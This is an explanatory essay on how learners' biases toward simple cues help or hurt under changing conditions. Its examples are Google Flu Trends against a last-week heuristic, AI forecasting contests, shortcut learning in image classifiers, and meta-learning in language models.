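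That stability depends on a preference for small weights, an inductive bias that can also cause errors. With 500 features and 50 examples, the solution with the smallest weights recovers on average only a tenth of each true weight. The model misses most of a pattern that is spread evenly over the features, but loses little of one that lies mainly in a few directions in which the inputs vary strongly, because small weights are enough to capture it. Large models thus reduce variance in much the same way as take-the-best does, by favouring some solutions in advance, and whether this helps again depends on the environment.

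Later work supports the view that parameter counts were the wrong measure. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined the classic examples outside deep learning, which involve regression, decision trees and boosting. They found that earlier researchers had changed how they enlarged the model partway along the curve. When Curth and colleagues replaced the parameter count with a measure of how flexibly the model responds to data, the familiar U-shape returned. Wilson likewise reproduces double descent with a simple linear model and sees nothing in it peculiar to neural networks.

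Error can be divided into bias, variance and noise for networks of any size, and a strong bias is still advisable when data are scarce and noisy. But having many parameters does not necessarily give a network high variance. Large networks have strong biases, including one toward simple functions, so we cannot infer from the contests of 1999 and 2003 how take-the-best would perform against them.

Low variance also offers less protection once the environment changes. If a network learns to rely on the same unreliable cue in every training run, its variance is low, and its bias is also low as long as that cue correlates with the right one. When the correlation breaks, relying on the unreliable cue produces consistent errors, and more examples from the old environment will not correct them.

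## Google Flu Trends against last week's figure

Google Flu Trends is a well-documented example of a model relying on a cue that worked throughout training but failed later. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate the amount of flu in the United States from people's searches, and closed it in 2015. In that time, both the disease and people's reasons for searching changed. Repeating the last official figure over those years would have produced about half the model's error.

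### How Google built and enlarged the model

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports each Friday what share of the previous week's doctor visits were related to flu. Google's engineers wanted an estimate for the current week. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) describes how the engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and combined them in a weighted sum. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008, where its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

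Correlation ignores constant errors, so that score could be high even if the predictions were far off. Predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, though each is 10 too low. The test data also came from another season in which flu peaked in winter, so they could not show how accurate the model would be during an outbreak at a different time of year.

The first swine flu cases appeared in March 2009, and the outbreak peaked in October. For months, Google Flu Trends underestimated the number of flu-related doctor visits. Google responded by expanding the model to about 160 variables. The new version did well at first, but between August 2011 and September 2013 it overestimated visits in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50%. The engineers asked whether their model was too simple, and revised it in 2013 and again in 2014. Google shut it down in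 2015.

### Two changes behind the errors

The model erred in opposite directions in 2009 and in 2011–2013, which suggests more than one thing had changed. Google never published the search terms, so outsiders have had to infer the causes.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues trace the first failure to the season of the disease. The engineers' method favoured any query whose popularity had risen and fallen with flu, whatever the reason. Some queries match because ill people type them, but others might match only because people type them in winter. If flu peaks in winter in every training year, the data provide little basis for preferring one kind to the other. During a spring and summer outbreak, winter queries stay rare while people fall ill, so a model that relies on them underestimates flu. The link between season and illness was thus a spurious correlation. Swine flu also had different symptoms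 from past years' flu, such as diarrhoea, and infected more young people, according to *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt in Behavioral Scientist from a 2022 book by Gerd Gigerenzer.

The later overestimates probably had more to do with a change in why people searched. Google's engineers suggested in 2013 that news reports had led healthy people to look up flu out of curiosity. If every 100 searches used to accompany 10 doctor visits, and news coverage adds 50 searches by healthy people, the model predicts 15 visits when there are still only 10, an overestimate of 50%. Such a change in the relation between searches and illness is a concept shift. Adding more search terms would not have helped much if the news increased searches for all of them together.

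Google Flu Trends' failure resembles the pursuit of a proxy goal, although the model only made estimates and had no goal. It kept basing those estimates on search activity after searches had stopped being a good measure of illness.

### Last week's figure as a forecast

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with what they call the recency heuristic, the rule that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's. If oₜ is the CDC's figure for week t, the prediction pₜ is

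pₜ = oₜ₋₁

The recency heuristic has no weights to estimate, so it cannot overfit. The comparison covered every week for which Google's predictions exist, from March 2007 to August 2015, and used the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the miss regardless of direction. Flu accounted for 1.8% of doctor visits on average, so always predicting zero would have given an error of 1.8 percentage points. Google Flu Trends had a mean error of 0.38 points, and the recency heuristic 0.20. The heuristic was also closer in most weeks in each of the ten US regions that the CDC monitors.

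The CDC revises its figures after first publishing them, and the main analysis used the final versions, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. In a footnote, Katsikopoulos and colleagues report repeating the analysis with the initial figures for the weeks in which these were available. They also tested a simple regression that multiplies last week's figure by one number and adds another, with both numbers re-estimated every week.

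| Method | Mean absolute error, final reports (percentage points) | Mean absolute error, initial reports (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's figure | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on last week's figure | about 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Always zero | 1.8 | 1.94 |

The heuristic's lead over Google shrinks from 0.18 to 0.15 points, and the regression moves ahead of the heuristic on average. But the regression's error was larger than the heuristic's in more than half of the weeks, so its better average must come from smaller errors in the weeks when the heuristic had large errors.

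These results are weaker evidence for simplicity than the paper's title implies by contrasting "big data" with "a single data point". The regression learns its two numbers from past data and still did about as well as the heuristic, or better. Both methods use the latest official figure as input. Google's original model estimated illness from searches alone, so nothing in its input could correct it when the relationship between searches and illness changed. Lazer and colleagues, whom the paper cites, had already found that regressions on past CDC reports were more accurate than Google Flu Trends.

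Google updated its estimate daily, but the heuristic relies on weekly figures. On a Friday it can use the previous week's figure, but on a Monday the newest one available is a week older. Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared the heuristic's Friday prediction with Google's final one, probably made on the Saturday, so their results do not show which would have been more accurate earlier in the week.

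Not every rule that uses a single past figure predicts well. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues predicted each week's figure from the same week a year earlier, the mean absolute error rose to 0.73 points and the rule missed the swine flu. This rule is as simple as the recency heuristic, but like Google's model, it assumes that flu comes at the same time each year.

### Simplicity or adaptability

Oxford economist Jennifer Castle (2021) argues in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* that Katsikopoulos and colleagues confuse simplicity with adaptability, a forecast's ability to follow changes in the process behind the data. A model that predicts the same average every week is one of the simplest possible, but it usually forecasts badly. A complex method that combined a standard smoothing technique with a neural network won the M4 competition, a large contest between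 forecasting methods.

Her main argument concerns a sudden change in the average. If flu has long accounted for 2% of visits, then jumps to 5% and stays there, a fixed model that learned the old average keeps predicting 2%.

| Week | Actual share | Fixed model's prediction | Fixed model's error | Recency prediction | Recency error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
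| 3 | 5% | 2% | 3 | 2% | 3 |
| 4 | 5% | 2% | 3 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 5% | 2% | 3 | 5% | 0 |

Neither method predicts the jump, but the fixed model keeps missing by 3 points every week until someone updates it, while the recency rule misses only once. Castle explains that the latest observation already reflects everything that has changed, including causes nobody has measured.

The drawback of the recency rule is that it carries last week's noise into this week's forecast. Suppose each week's figure is the average μ plus an independent random disturbance εₜ with variance σ². A fixed model with the right average misses by εₜ, so its squared error averages σ². The recency rule misses by εₜ − εₜ₋₁, so its squared error averages 2σ².

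Whether the recency rule is worth its extra noise depends on how large the shifts are compared with the noise. If σ is 0.3 points, the squared error in a stable week averages 0.09 for the fixed model and 0.18 for the recency rule. After the jump from 2% to 5%, the fixed model's squared error averages 9.09. In each further week at the new level, the recency rule's squared error is lower by 8.91 on average, which offsets its extra error from 99 stable weeks. If the average had moved by only 0.2 points, the fixed model's squared error would have averaged 0.13, still below the recency rule's 0.18 even though the model assumed the wrong average.

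The recency rule also does badly when a quantity keeps growing. If infections double every week, last week's figure is always half the current one. Castle therefore warns against using the rule while an epidemic is growing exponentially. She still sees some use in search data, and cites a 2009 study by Jurgen Doornik in which searches for "cough" and "high fever" were associated with more flu-related visits and searches for "school holidays" with fewer. She recommends building adaptability into large models.

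Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, accept the analysis of the jump and treat it as an example of their own approach. In their view, adaptability is a property of a single model, whereas ecological rationality concerns the choice of a model for a situation. They also answer the point about growth with a family of rules that continue part of the latest trend:

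pₜ = oₜ₋₁ + a(oₜ₋₁ − oₜ₋₂)

With a = 0 the rule is the recency heuristic, and with a = 1 it predicts that the last change will repeat in full. If the figure goes from 2% to 4% and then to 8%, the recency heuristic predicts 4% for the third week and the rule with a = 1 predicts 6%, which halves the error. The value of a hardly mattered on the flu data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the mean absolute error stayed between 0.172 and 0.198 percentage points.

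The two sides also disagree about overfitting. Castle maintains that strict selection can prevent it. If 10,000 irrelevant variables are tested at a false-alarm rate of 0.0001, only one passes on average. Katsikopoulos and colleagues object that Google had cut 50 million queries to 45 variables and the model still failed. That is true, but it is consistent with Castle's view that overfitting and forecast failure are separate problems, because a query can track illness for good reason in the training years and still mislead once healthy people start typing it.

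Castle's explanation, that the recency heuristic won because it was adaptable, is the more convincing one. The regression did as well without ignoring earlier data, and the rule based on the previous year's figure did badly despite its simplicity. Still, the reply is right that adaptability has to suit the environment. When shifts are small and there is much noise, a forecaster does better to adapt slowly.

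### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer, who co-wrote the flu paper, draws a broader lesson that he calls the stable-world principle: "Complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations" for which large amounts of data are available. Human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) bases the principle on decision theory's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, as in a lottery, people know all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they do not know all the possible outcomes, or the outcomes change unexpectedly. The principle is meant to explain why computers excel at chess and Go but struggle to predict elections and financial crises. In the book excerpt, Gigerenzer applies it to "all algorithms that use the past to predict an indeterminable future".

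Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite evidence from other forecasting problems. A 1998 review by William Sherden found that economists' forecasts were more accurate than simple heuristics for stable quantities such as government spending, but less accurate for volatile ones such as interest rates. In a survey of 97 comparisons, the more complex forecasting models had, on average, 27% more error than the simpler ones.

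Later tests on flu partly support the principle. Gigerenzer reports that Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared the recency heuristic with a neural network and three other statistical models. None of the models beat the heuristic one or two weeks ahead, but the neural network predicted best at three or four weeks. Another test covered February 2021 to May 2022, when the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted the usual spread of flu. The most accurate method was exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent weeks count most, and none of the more complex models consistently beat recency. The neural network's advantage at three or four weeks fits the principle poorly, because the future is usually less certain further ahead. A better explanation is that last week's figure soon goes out of date, while a model that has learned how flu seasons usually develop can still help predict flu a month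 ahead.

### AI forecasters in 2026

General forecasting contests test the principle on a wider range of events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a seasonal cup open to people and machines. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI system won it for the first time in September 2026. The news agency AFP reported in October that AI systems took the top two places.

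Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
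| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935), so it is a statistical tie. This does not prove that the teams are equally good, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. On another set of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also puts the best AI systems about level with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction.

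Most of these questions are not about small, well-defined worlds. One, from spring 2026, was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March, and others concerned elections, wars and epidemics. Gigerenzer says complex algorithms could not predict elections and financial crises, so these contests are a fair test of his principle as a claim about AI.

The results of 2026 contradict the claim that human judgement has an advantage over complex algorithms under uncertainty. The claim was reasonable a year earlier, when the professionals led by 20 points. Complex algorithms may well do better in stable worlds than in unstable ones, but that is no reason to prefer people or simple rules in the unstable ones. The contests compare bots with people, so they do not show whether simple rules can match the bots. Repeating the last figure is still hard to beat for flu forecasts one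 or two weeks ahead.

Part of the explanation is how these systems get their information. A bot is usually a large language model plus a program that, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), leads the model through a long research process. The model resembles Google Flu Trends in that its weights stay fixed while it works, but the program collects current information for each question, which makes the bot, in Castle's terms, a complex system that adapts. According to Metaculus, the winner of the spring 2026 bot contest ran several news and web searches before every forecast, and even the platform's own basic bots receive a news summary and the day's date.

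Fresh input alone does not keep a model accurate. Google Flu Trends received new searches every week, but its weights could only convert a number of searches into a number of visits, and that conversion had become wrong. A language model can read the latest official figure, or an article explaining that a news story has caused a surge in searches, and use either to correct its estimate. The correction still depends on the model's learned biases about which reports are reliable and how much to adjust the estimate.

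Metaculus gives its own bots an instruction similar to the recency heuristic, telling them that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. These bots were not among the ten best in spring 2026, so the instruction cannot explain the leaders' success, but it shows that a very complex system can include a simple rule.

Reading the news also brings in noise along with the signal, the same drawback Castle found in the recency rule. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI tied to market prices will move whenever the market does. In its example, human forecasters barely changed their estimates after striking news that came without any signal from the US central bank, and they were right. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound for systems that rely on market prices.

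Performance on ordinary questions also may not carry over to other kinds of questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. He adds that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. A forecaster who gives extra weight to the status quo will tend to make this mistake in a field that changes quickly, much as the recency heuristic lags behind a growing epidemic.

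## Image classifiers that rely on texture, background and other simple cues

An image classifier is a network that assigns a category to a picture. Its developers supply pixels and labels, and training determines which properties of the picture the network uses as cues, whereas the engineers behind Google Flu Trends picked their cues from a list of search queries. A network could identify a cow in a photograph from several cues, such as the animal's outline, the look of its hide or the grass it stands on. Which cues it uses depends only partly on how reliable each one was in training.

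### A measurable bias toward simple functions

Goldblum and colleagues argued that neural networks succeed on many tasks because they favour simple patterns and real data are simple too. Testing this requires measuring the bias and then changing it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did both on a small artificial problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Each input is a row of seven binary digits, so there are 128 inputs, and a function labels each one 0 or 1. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3 × 10³⁸.

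They wrote each function as a string of 128 labels, one for each input in a fixed order, and scored the string with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is related to file-compression methods. The score is low for strings that repeat a short pattern, such as the 010101… given by a function that copies the last input digit, and high for strings that keep producing new patterns, such as a series of coin tosses.

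Mingard and colleagues gave an untrained ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The simplest functions were far more likely than the rest, and the probability of a function fell exponentially with its complexity K, roughly as 2^(−K). If every function were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have turned up twice.

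The exact rate at which probability falls with complexity matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so if each has probability 2^(−K), the network is about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at each level of complexity would grow as 2^(0.2K), and the network would be about 1,000 times as likely to produce a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 50. It would hardly ever produce a simple function, even though each simple function would still be more likely than each complex one.

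Larger initial weights weaken the bias in networks with one type of unit. Mingard and colleagues used this effect to compare strongly and weakly biased networks, training each on 64 of the inputs until it made no errors and testing it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex targets.

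The same change to the weights also raised the error on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). When the researchers made the MNIST task more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the training labels, the strongly biased network lost much of its advantage.

This is good evidence that the bias toward simplicity helps networks generalize, since earlier studies could not vary its strength. But the training and test labels in the miniature world come from the same function, so the experiment involves no distribution shift. The function that the strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the target, which suggests what could go wrong under a shift.

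### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it works on new examples from the training source but fails under other conditions where the intended rule would still work. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network had learned to use location, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes moved to other corners.

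Similarly, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how much networks rely on a simple cue when a complex one is also available. Each picture in one class showed the digit 0 above a car, and each picture in the other showed the digit 1 above a truck, so a network could use either half to tell the classes apart. To find out which half it used, they replaced one half of each test picture with the matching half of a randomly chosen picture. Replacing the digits reduced the performance of all four standard networks they tested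 to chance, while replacing the vehicles had no effect. The vehicles were not too hard to learn, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

Relying on the digits in that experiment did not reduce accuracy as long as the test pictures resembled the training ones, but in an experiment by Shah and colleagues, relying on a simple cue reduced accuracy even on test data like the training data. They measure a cue's simplicity by how few straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. If low values of a cue always mean class A and high values class B, the boundary needs one piece, but if the classes alternate in seven bands, it needs six. They gave networks a one-piece cue that was right 95% of the time and many six-piece cues that were always right. The networks scored about 95% on new data but only 50% when the simple cue was scrambled, so they had not used the perfect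 cues at all. With the simple cue removed, the same networks learned the others and scored 100%.

These networks scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, higher than the simple cue alone would permit. They had apparently memorized many of the exceptions to that cue instead of learning a cue without exceptions. In effect they followed a rule like take-the-best, but with the cues ordered by simplicity instead of validity. The bias toward simplicity prevailed even though the data favoured the complex cues, although Wilson's point that data can override a soft bias still holds in principle. Averaging several independently trained networks did not solve the problem, because they all relied on the same cue.

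It is less certain how common such extreme cases are outside the laboratory, since natural photographs are not split into an easy half and a hard half. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this evidence comes from partly artificial datasets, which researchers chose because they lacked a rigorous general definition of a "feature" and could define one more easily in such data.

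### Reliable cues and available cues

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) describe cues by two properties that they could vary separately, rather than as simple or complex. Predictivity is how often a cue indicates the correct label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input, which depends, for example, on how many pixels the cue occupies. They measure shortcut bias by comparing the network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, because some reliance on a second cue is often justified.

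When one cue in an artificial dataset predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and another does so 85% of the time, the best classifier relies more on the first. Networks relied too heavily on the less accurate cue when its signal was 64 times as strong, and deeper networks did so to a greater degree. In a version with images, the colour of a circle and the colour of a square both indicated the label. Enlarging the circle made a standard network rely too heavily on its colour, even when the square's colour predicted the label more accurately.

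For a simplified two-layer network, Hermann and colleagues derived how the two quantities trade off. Let a be a cue's availability and μ the distance between its average value in either class and the dividing line, in standard deviations. A network with ordinary nonlinear units is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 if

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

A cue that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04, and one that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28. The less reliable cue therefore has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as available. The derivation uses several approximations, so the threshold is only a rough guide. In a purely linear network, availability makes no difference.

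The effect also appears in more natural pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds on various backgrounds. They kept the bird a 99% reliable cue and varied the reliability of the background. As the background became more reliable, the networks' accuracy fell sharply on pictures where the background contradicted the bird, much further than the best classifier's did. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks classify more of these birds correctly.

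### A background cue against a shape cue

A small calculation separates the effect of the data from the effect of the learner's bias. Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels. In training, the background (grass or sand) indicates the right animal in 95% of images, and the animal's shape does so in 90%. After deployment, people photograph the animals anywhere, so the background is right in only 50% of images, while shape is still right in 90%. If the errors of the two cues are independent, the images divide as follows.

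| | Both cues right | Only background right | Only shape right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 85.5% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Use | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% |

The shape and background cues disagree in 14% of the training images, and the background is right in about two thirds of those. No way of combining the two predictions therefore beats following the background alone, which gives 95% accuracy. In use, the cues disagree in half of the images, and shape is right in nine tenths of those. The classifier that follows the background falls to 50% accuracy, while one that follows shape would have stayed at 90%.

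A model can fail this way without preferring simple cues, because the background scores higher in training. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of case a structural failure. The background would also score higher on held-back images from the same source, by 95 to 90, so that test would support the wrong choice. The learner's bias matters when the background's training score is lower.

| Background right in training | Score from background | Score from shape | What decides between the cues |
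|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | The data, in favour of background |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | The learner's bias |
| 85% | 85% | 90% | The data favour shape, but a strong bias can still select background |

The middle row is a case of underspecification if the network can use only one cue at a time. The last row matches the reliabilities in Hermann and colleagues' artificial data. In all three rows, a classifier that relies on the background is 50% accurate in deployment.

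A developer could add training images with random backgrounds. If these make up a share q of the total, the background rule is right in 95 − 45q percent of the images, which drops below 90 percent once q exceeds one ninth. In deployment also, if fewer than one in nine images have random backgrounds, the background rule is still the more accurate one on average, although it gets half of those images wrong.

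### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about cues in image classifiers concerns texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. Both the people and the networks had recognized nearly all of the original objects and textures.

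The score, called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = (shape answers) / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Classifier | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that networks' reliance on texture was mostly a bias learned from the training data, where it worked well. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the outlines but made texture useless as a cue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. A network can do well on ordinary ImageNet pictures without learning whole shapes. One that saw only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its five best guesses for 70% of them. When the same kind of network was trained and tested on the repainted pictures,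 the figure was 10%.

Later researchers have questioned whether the test measures reliance on texture. The score is the percentage of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. A model that gives 90 shape answers and 10 texture answers to 100 pictures therefore gets the same 90% as a model that gives 9 shape answers, 1 texture answer and 90 answers that match neither. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows examples in which the supposed texture includes outlines of the object it was taken from.

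Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise the same objection about stray outlines and add two more. The texture covered the whole picture, including the background, so the networks received much more of it than of the shape. People answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have prompted them to think of shape. Hermann and colleagues cite an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues that independently supports the objection about coverage. When the texture in the background was faded, models classified by shape more often.

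Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured the loss of accuracy. They disrupted shape by cutting pictures into tiles and shuffling the tiles, reduced texture by smoothing surfaces, and removed colour by converting pictures to grey. The table gives each viewer's accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of that viewer's accuracy on the originals.

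| Viewer | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed from the images, but only 28% when small tiles of each image were rearranged. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, like the form of an ear or a wheel, and are not inherently biased toward texture.

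The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks, because the treatments differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in a picture, while shuffling 6 by 6 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Part of any bigger loss from shuffling would therefore be expected even from a network that uses both cues equally. Comparing people and networks under the same treatment avoids this problem and gives clear results. The basic ResNet-50 depended on small intact details far more than people did, and modern training removed over two thirds of that gap without changing the architecture.

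CLIP, a model trained on pictures together with text, came closest to people in every column. Newer training did not help every network, however. EfficientNet, for example, kept only 24% of its accuracy when small tiles of the image were shuffled. All the models compared have fewer than 90 million weights, so these scores may not hold for the much larger systems now used to process images.

Researchers still use the cue-conflict test but interpret its results more narrowly. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a training method based on edges brought a model's answers on the test close to people's. Citing Burgert and colleagues, it describes this as a shift in preference toward shape and does not claim that the model relies less on texture. The 2018 figures seem best read the same way, because they show how four networks classified images in which two cues conflicted, not which cues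 those networks needed to classify ordinary photographs.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so researchers can test for underspecification by changing only the seed.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger image collection. They tested all the copies on distorted versions of the test pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

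| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy one standard deviation below the average scored about 17%, and a copy one standard deviation above it scored 22%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did little to predict which copies would do better. Pretraining on more data made BiT much more accurate under distortion, but its copies still differed.

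These differences are small compared with the drop that all copies shared. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's score by 56 points, while the typical difference between copies was two or three. Most of the failure therefore came from something the copies had in common, either the training data or the biases of the architecture and training method. Copies with similar scores can also make different errors. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase is expected because two models that are usually wrong have many ways to disagree.

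The random seed can matter more when a decision depends on a single model. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities on the four types of camera in the training data, but their probabilities had clearly different errors on a fifth type that was absent from it. Testing both copies on the four familiar types would have given a clinic no reason to choose one over the other.

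In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, by contrast, every network used the same cue. The size of the difference between the cues probably explains this. Every seed leads to the same cue when it is far simpler than the rest, but if several cues are about equally available and reliable, small chance differences early in training can determine which one a network uses.

### When a simple cue is a good bet

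A bias toward simplicity helps when the rule to be learned is simple and there are too few examples to identify it. Mingard and colleagues showed this directly, and added that too strong a bias would be harmful because it would prevent a model from learning complex functions.

How useful a cue is depends on the environment. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in the same way on photographs, medical images and satellite images. The networks relied most on local shape in photographs, on colour in most of the medical collections and on texture in satellite images. These differences make sense, because colour carries diagnostic information in skin disease and stained tissue, while fields and residential areas have a characteristic surface but no characteristic outline. Geirhos and colleagues used repainted photographs to train networks to ignore texture. Training a satellite classifier to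 do the same would deprive it of its best cue.

A network's architecture also affects which cues are easy to learn, even when the data stay the same. In the experiment with stars and moons, location was the easy cue for a network that had a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network applies the same detectors everywhere, so it could not have used that shortcut.

Relying on simple cues fails when a cue is easy to extract but linked to the label only by how the data were collected. The hospital token predicted pneumonia because of which hospitals supplied the scans. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. A classifier that ignored these marks would have scored worse in training, but the marks would be missing if the system examined patients before a doctor had. A developer has to know why the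 cue and the label went together to see the problem, because neither the cue's simplicity nor its training score reveals it.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a hard visual problem is probably a shortcut, because vision took millions of years to evolve and has puzzled engineers for decades. One application is to train a deliberately small network on the same data. If it does well on a task that ought to be hard, the data probably contain a shortcut. The reasoning is sound if the task is in fact hard, but the developer has to judge that in advance. For example, a small network might do well on satellite images by using texture, which could be the intended solution there.

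## Language models shaped by the statistics of their training text

Networks of the same design learned to rely on local shape in photographs and on texture in satellite images, so much of a model's bias can come from its training environment. A language model's training environment is an enormous collection of documents, in which developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). People then use the model for very different tasks, such as decoding a cipher or writing a program, and the patterns it learned from the documents still affect its output.

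### How a network learns what to expect

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, shows on a small scale how experience produces such expectations. Researchers train a network on thousands of tasks instead of one:

1. Choose a task, which consists of a series of inputs x₁, x₂, … with correct answers y₁, y₂, …
2. Give the network the first input and let it assign a probability to each possible answer. Then give it the correct answer and the next input, and continue to the end of the series.
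3. Add up the penalties −log p(yₜ | x₁, …, xₜ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), which are large wherever the network gave the correct answer a low probability, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.
4. Repeat with other tasks until the network stops improving.

After training, the network's weights stay fixed, but it can still learn a new task because its input includes earlier examples of that task. This is called in-context learning, and a language model also does it when someone includes a few solved examples in a request.

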